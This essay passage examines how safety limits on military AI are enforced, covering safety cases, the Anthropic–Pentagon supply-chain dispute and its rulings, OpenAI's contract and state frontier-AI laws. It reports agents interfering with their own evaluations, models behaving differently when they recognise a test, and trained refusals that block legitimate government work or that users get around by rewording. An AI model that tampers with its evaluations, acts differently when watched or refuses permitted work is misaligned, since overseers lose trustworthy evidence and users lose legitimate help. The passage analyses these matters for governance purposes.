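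These incidents count against part of Khlaaf and Myers West's 2025 argument, which treated claims that models "strategically" undermine safety measures as speculative and too vague to verify. A year later, agents were interfering with the measures used to evaluate them. A hazard analysis that considered only broken parts and unintentional errors would probably have missed this, so the laboratories had a good reason to look for it.

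The incidents also support the older discipline. A test environment has a definite purpose and boundary, so engineers could write an ordinary safety case claiming that no agent can reach an outside system. They would have to consider what happens if the isolation fails, and whether one agent's discovery could help the others. Boeing's engineers warned in the 1960s against overlooking shared failures, and an analyst who treated 1,200 copies of similar software as independent would make that mistake.

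If an agent can change the settings of its own evaluation, a good score may no longer be useful evidence in a safety case. The UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave differently when they recognise a test. This uncertainty weakens the evidence, as the missing camouflage did in the lorry trials, but it is harder to fix because the testers may not know how the models recognised the test.

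None of these cases was a military deployment, and they do not show that any army has lowered its standards. They matter to defence because OpenAI is one of the companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This engineering remedy ranks near the top of those listed in *MIL-STD-882*.

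### When a practice keeps its force

A safety practice seems to remain effective after moving between sectors when its new users also adopt the parts that make it hard to satisfy. Fault trees remained useful on airliners because Boeing gathered new failure data and the Federal Aviation Administration could still refuse to approve the aircraft. NATO weakened the civilian software standard it adopted, though readers can see by how much if they compare the two texts. On Watchkeeper, the civilian-derived maintenance rule was carried over unchanged, but staff did not follow it.

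The difficult parts of a safety case are a stated use, a limit that the supplier did not choose, and a reviewer who can reject the case. Frontier safety cases often lack a stated use and nearly always lack an outside limit, so a ministry that accepted one as it stands would get less than *Def Stan 00-56* requires. Changing the name would not help much. The Nimrod safety case had the right name, the right definition and a stated use, but it lacked an effective reviewer.

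A defence ministry could supply much of the missing rigour itself. If it wants a model to summarise intelligence reports, it can decide how many missed warnings per thousand it will tolerate, have people outside the project look for reasons the safety argument might fail, and repeat the tests on every new version. It should set the limit before it sees the laboratory's results, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose one that the model already meets.

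## Who can enforce a safety limit on military AI

A defence ministry that sets its own limit on an AI model can also lift it, and if the model runs on a classified network, outsiders may never find out. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two of its own limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. Much of the dispute was about how a supplier could enforce any limit.

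### Five means of enforcement

When a contract cites a standard such as *MIL-STD-882*, the buyer can demand evidence and reject equipment that does not meet it. The buyer can also waive the requirement or accept the remaining risk. The buyer's own inspectors and testers are most likely to notice a breach, so a ministry that cuts their work, as Perry's 1994 memorandum encouraged, makes its standards harder to enforce.

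Before an aircraft's first flight, certification puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so the authority doesn't have to catch anyone breaking a rule. Missing documents were enough to stop Euro Hawk. Once an aircraft is in service, the authority depends on reports from the people who fly and maintain it, but Watchkeeper's operators had come to accept its fault codes. The authority can also grant exceptions, and a military authority belongs to the ministry whose aircraft it judges, so ministers can change its rules.

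A statute is the hardest of these limits to remove because only the legislature can repeal it. But legislators often let officials make exceptions, and a court can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Auditors, legislators and employees may notice a breach, though secrecy makes this much less likely in defence.

A supplier can waive its own usage policy for a customer it trusts. Anthropic had done so for the Pentagon, and by January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main public account of these arrangements, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it would learn of a breach only if a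 user or contractor told it.

A refusal trained into the model needs no inspector, because the model declines the request when it is made. The supplier can remove the refusal only by training a new version, and users may find wording that gets around it. The model may also refuse requests it should accept. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to arrange suitable access.

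A model that enforces a safety limit can fail by refusing legitimate requests or by accepting forbidden ones, and even low error rates add up over many requests. The following figures are invented and assume that errors are independent. If a model wrongly refuses 1 legitimate request in 1,000, an operation that needs 2,000 requests has about an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of at least one wrong refusal. If the model correctly refuses 99 forbidden requests in 100, a user who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting past it.

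Training a model to refuse works best when the danger is visible in the request. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, but a request to summarise someone's messages looks much the same whether that person is a foreign spy or one of a million Americans under surveillance. Anthropic's two limits relied heavily on the contract because they concerned the purpose of a task, which a model often cannot detect.

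| Means | Who can waive it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cited in a contract | The buyer | The buyer's inspectors and testers |
| Certificate | The certifying authority | The authority before use; operators and investigators afterwards |
| Statute | The legislature, or officials it has authorised | Auditors, legislators, employees and people with a right to sue |
| Usage policy | The supplier | The customer and its contractors; the supplier only if it can see the use |
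| Trained refusal | The supplier, by retraining | The user, who may have no reason to report that a refusal failed |

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat those terms as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

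In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, which the Pentagon runs. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the same two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei's argument for limiting surveillance was mainly that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, American agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of such records into detailed profiles. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

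The private negotiations stayed polite, according to Judge Lin's order, but both sides also argued in public. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

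Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even outside defence.

The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two statutes. Its main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the company had demanded a role in approving military decisions.

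The evidence for both claims was thin. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The claim about an "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

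On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. It published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused. It also said its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance.

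The contract mostly defines these promises by reference to existing rules. The Pentagon may not let the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the clause adds no limit where no rule requires it. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not apply. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, also tied to existing law.

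OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates, and company staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI may therefore be better placed to notice a breach, and it said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, but his complaint is partly fair for uses that no existing rule forbids.

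### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress had given the Pentagon two powers under different statutes. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply chains across the federal government. A company can challenge an exclusion under § 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

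The early decisions differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under § 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

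Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks and concluded that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in the Pentagon's regulations.

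Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

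Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision concerned only § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use.

The majority gave these words their ordinary dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To manipulate can mean to control something skilfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a hostile motive. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but its account quotes the opinion closely.

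| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Hostile intent needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was there a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

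Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes and different government actions. Lin had no power to review the exclusion under § 4713, and the appeals court was not reviewing the president's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors. While both rulings remain in force, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for unrelated business.

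Their accounts of the Pentagon's motives are much harder to reconcile, because they concern the same officials acting within a few days in the same dispute. The courts also gave different weight to the Pentagon's judgement. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeals judges had questioned at the 19 May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a model and found none.

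The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude. These refusals had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The majority found the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation deeply sobering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

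The CDC's experience is poor evidence for that fear, since it involved a civilian agency and a model that Anthropic had not adapted for government work. But the government also worried that a supplier might build in undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. That concern is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, but testers could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

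Any company's model carries the same risk, however. According to Judge Lin's order, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals court's ruling, argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to target people who subvert products by deception, and that the majority had removed the idea of hostility from the law's wording. As CCIA quotes the dissent, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

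If Henderson is right about the consequences, the ruling gives suppliers a reason to avoid limits they can enforce. OpenAI runs its own filters and can watch for breaches, so it can restrict military use more than Anthropic could through its usage policy. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but if it later decided the filters were unreasonable, the majority's reading could allow it to exclude OpenAI too.

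Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described different threats. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

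### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the budget, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. The appeals court majority likewise wrote that balancing the risks of military AI is a job for the president and the defence secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

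The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander who relies on several companies' models might also have to remember several sets of rules, and any of those companies could change its terms or owners. If the commander has to phone a company for an exception during an attack, the answer may come too late.

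Anthropic's best argument is that it knows some of Claude's weaknesses better than the customer does, because it trained and tested the model, and that it can decline a sale if the customer disagrees. By warning that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, Anthropic claims no more authority over military operations than a crane manufacturer claims over a building site by stating a maximum load. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

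This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Engineers can test reliability, and Anthropic could in principle drop the limit once a model was reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance rested partly on a view of what a democracy should allow, which elected officials have a better claim to decide. But "all lawful uses" gives little protection where the law is out of date, and officials who want a new use often rely on secret advice from their own lawyers about whether it is legal.

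The two positions are partly compatible, because the government can choose another supplier and the supplier can refuse to sell. If the Pentagon does not want Claude in its systems, it makes sense to go further and keep the model out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but that reason does not extend to forbidding those contractors to use Claude for anything at all. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, far more than the value of its Pentagon contract. A supplier facing a loss on that scale may not feel free to refuse.

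### The Pentagon's own limit on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own limit, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot.

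The procedure resembles certification. Developers must show by realistic testing that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander set, or else stop or ask for instructions. For most new autonomous weapons, senior officials review the plan before formal development and the weapon before troops receive it. Some defensive systems, such as a ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt.

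The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A future secretary could rewrite the whole directive, since it is department policy rather than a statute. The people most likely to notice a breach work for the Pentagon. Congress now gets more information because it requires notice when the directive changes, and yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

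The directive is more detailed than Anthropic's limit in some respects, because it specifies tests and the officials responsible. But it applies to weapons, so it may not cover a language model that suggests targets to a person who then approves them. If that person approved nearly every suggestion, the model would have much of the influence of an autonomous weapon without the same review.

### Security powers over civilian AI

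In June 2026 the US government also began to use security powers over models sold to the public. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said it did not create a licensing requirement.

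On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls carry legal penalties and normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreign buyers. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

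An AI company might reasonably doubt that a request is voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. The arrangement somewhat resembles certification, because officials can see a model before the public does and can delay its release. But a certifying authority publishes the standards an applicant must meet, while in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (2026). Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials have waived a requirement or a company has failed one.

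The Commerce Department restricted the company's civilian sales of ordinary AI products in a way that governments have long restricted weapons and other sensitive technology. The department is a civilian body, so this was not a military practice moving directly into civilian life. The government imposed these restrictions while resisting the company's own limits on military use.

### State laws on frontier developers

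California and New York have written their rules into statutes, which developers cannot waive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident.

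New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. For the largest laboratories, the publicity from a violation would probably matter more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law on detecting breaches. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's regulator relies mainly on the company's reports and on employees who come forward, whereas an auditor can look for problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to report.

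State AI laws affect the Pentagon only indirectly. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, somewhat like the EU AI Act's exclusion for defence. A state regulator could ask whether a developer had followed its published framework, but could not tell the armed forces how to use the model. The Pentagon may still benefit if an auditor finds a fault in a model that the military also uses.

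### When governments trade control for competence

Governments often need experts they do not employ. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus Control*, call the resulting problem the "governor's dilemma". A government gives a task to an outside body because that body is more capable, but the same ability makes it hard to supervise and gives it bargaining power. Tight controls may prevent the experts from using the skills the government wanted, or drive them away.

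A government would probably give up control when it urgently needs a rare skill, and take control back when it has other suppliers. The Pentagon's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors would never hold a veto over the department, and by May eight companies had agreed to supply its classified networks. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon probably thought it could do without Anthropic.

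Anthropic's Mythos model was harder to replace. After the company announced in April that it would use Mythos to find weaknesses in software, senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports cited in Judge Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. This happened within weeks of the Pentagon deciding that Anthropic was an unacceptable security risk.

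The case is only suggestive. Lin had already blocked the government-wide ban by then, so agencies may have gone back to what the law allowed. Officials may also have disagreed with each other. Political hostility to Anthropic, which Lin thought explained much of the government's conduct, has little to do with how easily the Pentagon could replace its models.

The Pentagon could reduce the dilemma by employing more people who can test frontier models, since it would depend less on suppliers to tell it what their models will refuse or get wrong. Buying from several companies also helps, but only if the military can switch between them quickly, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.
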